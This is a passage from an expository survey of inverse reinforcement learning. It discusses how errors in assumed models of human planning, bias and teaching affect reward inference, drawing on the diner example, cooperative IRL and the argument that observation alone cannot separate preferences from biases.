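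In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error in the inferred reward fell as the human model improved. They used three gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated players who misjudged the physics, planned too short-sightedly or had not finished learning. They also cloned the behaviour of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards the cloned behaviour, the inferred position of the landing pad approached the true one. These inference problems were easy because each had a single unknown number, which they assumed the data could identify.

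Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate dropped that assumption in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. If we have unlimited data from one environment and only want the best behaviour there, the model with action-level noise works for anyone who takes the best actions more often than the others in every state, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The fitted cost makes the most frequent action in each state the best one, so a wrong β does no harm. The diner does not meet this condition, because the most frequent choice at the doughnut shop's door is the wrong one.

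None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics. If either is wrong, shaping terms no longer cancel, so a cost that fits the behaviour perfectly can still lead to the wrong actions. In 2024 Skalse and Abate concluded that even mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' results are more hopeful, largely because their reward has only one parameter, which is identifiable, and this rules out this kind of ambiguity.

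### Short-sighted and still-learning people

A model of real people is likely to get the discount rate wrong, because people plan less far ahead when they are short of time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in each state. The Google route model, by contrast, used the same ten-step horizon everywhere.

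The researchers tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people playing a driving game. On held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for ordinary adversarial IRL, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. But the reward it learned was consistent with the one adversarial IRL learned, so the gain seems to come from a better account of how people plan and is weak evidence of a more accurate reward.

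In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. If we assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the robot can do nearly as well by copying the person's latest choice. But they prove that no algorithm can be sure of recovering the reward itself under this assumption. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers gives no further evidence of whether comedies are a close second or unbearable. If the person instead settles into noisy choices with a known β, the robot can recover the rewards from how often the person picks each option, once it fixes the rewards' overall level. The paper proves these results but leaves some other cases as conjectures.

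### Showing and doing

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A cook who is teaching might wash their hands with exaggerated care after touching raw chicken, so that the learner notices. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) model a teacher who thinks about what an observer would infer:

P(ξ | R) ∝ P_observer(R | ξ)^α

R is the true reward, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. Suppose two routes lead to goal X, and someone heading there takes each half the time. Someone heading for goal Y takes the outer route 10% of the time and the inner route 40% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer gives X a probability of 83% after seeing the outer route and 56% after seeing the inner route. With α = 5, a teacher who wants to indicate X takes the outer route 88% of the time.

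Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved to one of three possible goals, either just to reach it or to show a partner which goal was right. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would approach from a particular side. They did so in an average of 1.82 out of three attempts at each goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just trying to reach it.

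In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others took away points. People showing the task took winding paths over the safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm learned the tile values better from the paths of people showing the task, even though it modelled them as just doing it.

This benefit may depend on Ho and colleagues' restriction that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. Without it, an algorithm that did not model teaching could have assigned positive rewards to safe tiles because people walked in circles on them.

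Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build teaching into the problem. In cooperative IRL, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one of their examples, the two make paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to the person and a staple 0.52. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

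Someone working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.04. But the robot would then conclude that the person wants staples and make 90 of them, bringing the total reward to 47.84. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The best demonstration therefore earns slightly less by itself, and ordinary IRL would treat it as a mistake or a sign of indifference. The scheme relies on both the person and the robot understanding the game. If the person is just working and not trying to teach, the robot will infer too strong a preference from the two staples.

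### Preferences or biases?

All these methods start from some assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot supply this assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and turns any reward into behaviour. We can observe only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. The table lists four such pairs for the diner.

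| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| The café is better | Means to go there but gives in to temptation nearby |
| Whatever the diner does at each moment earns 1, and anything else earns 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing matters | Acts the same way whatever the reward |
| The reverse of the first reward | Reverses any reward it is given, then plans like the first planner |

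All four pairs predict every step the diner takes. Observing the same person under different dynamics resolved the ambiguity in the corridor with the trolley, but this required knowing how the person plans. New environments cannot help here because each pair can also match whatever the diner does in them.

We might hope to settle the matter by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any program for the sensible first pair can be extended to compute the diner's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines then turn that behaviour into the second or third pair, and reversing two signs gives the fourth. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible one. (This assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, since someone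 could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name.)

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human bias has to include many details. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The claim about length is a conjecture, but whether or not it is true, the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, and a robot that acted on the reversed reward would do the worst thing possible.

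If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an AI system cannot learn human values just by observing people, however much data or computing power it has. It also needs what they call normative assumptions, about which wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake. They compare this with David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the system must assume how answers relate to wants.

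### How much has to be assumed?

The argument does not show that the necessary assumptions are numerous or hard to find. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much can be learned from a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

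They simulated six demonstrators on 14 by 14 grids. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, two were time-inconsistent like the diners, and two misjudged how often their moves would fail. They also simulated a noisy version of each. The robot used a neural network that imitates a planning calculation. In some tests the researchers trained the network to plan like an assumed type of person, and in others the network learned how the demonstrator plans. The table gives the reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

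| Model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy optimiser | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumed near-optimal, exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

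Learning the planner worked best overall, but only because it coped with both noisy and noise-free demonstrators. Without noise, it did no better than assuming every demonstrator was optimal. An exact calculation with that same wrong assumption outperformed the learned planner for all six demonstrators, because the network plans imprecisely. Shah and colleagues concluded that the idea needs better learned planners to be practical. Each experiment also used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than one person is likely to give.

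One of their checks illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument by showing that a network can predict actions better yet infer a nearly useless reward when no assumption ties its planner to sensible behaviour. When the network started from an optimal planner, it predicted 63.6% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, and a robot using the inferred reward earned 88.5% of the maximum. Without that starting point, the network predicted 72.4% of the actions, but the robot earned only 2.6% of the maximum.

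Kim and colleagues, who learn from several imperfect demonstrators, instead assume nothing about how people err and limit only how much reward they lose by erring. They prove that fitting a noisy optimiser can leave a fixed error even when the demonstrators are arbitrarily close to optimal, because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often. But someone has to choose the limits. In the hyperbolic discounting example, a diner who eats doughnuts two times in three averages a reward of 4, and always going to the café would bring 8, so the diner loses 4. A limit below 4 would rule out the true rewards, while a generous one would also allow rewards under which doughnuts are better.

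Some situations reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the unknown preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. If the doctor decides optimally, missing a case must be four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, doctors with very different trade-offs would act alike. The paper proves that uncertain cases can identify the exact trade-off even when the person decides suboptimally. This is possible because the analysis restricts what the person can want and how they can decide, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any reward and any planner.

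What a helpful robot should do can depend on what it assumes about the diner. In the economists' view that Rawat and Rust describe, the diner had good reasons that the observer couldn't see for eating doughnuts on most days, so the robot should suggest the doughnut shop. If the robot allows for temptation, it should lead the diner to the café by another street. The diner's detour is some evidence for temptation, but only if we assume that people usually have a reason when they walk further than they need to.
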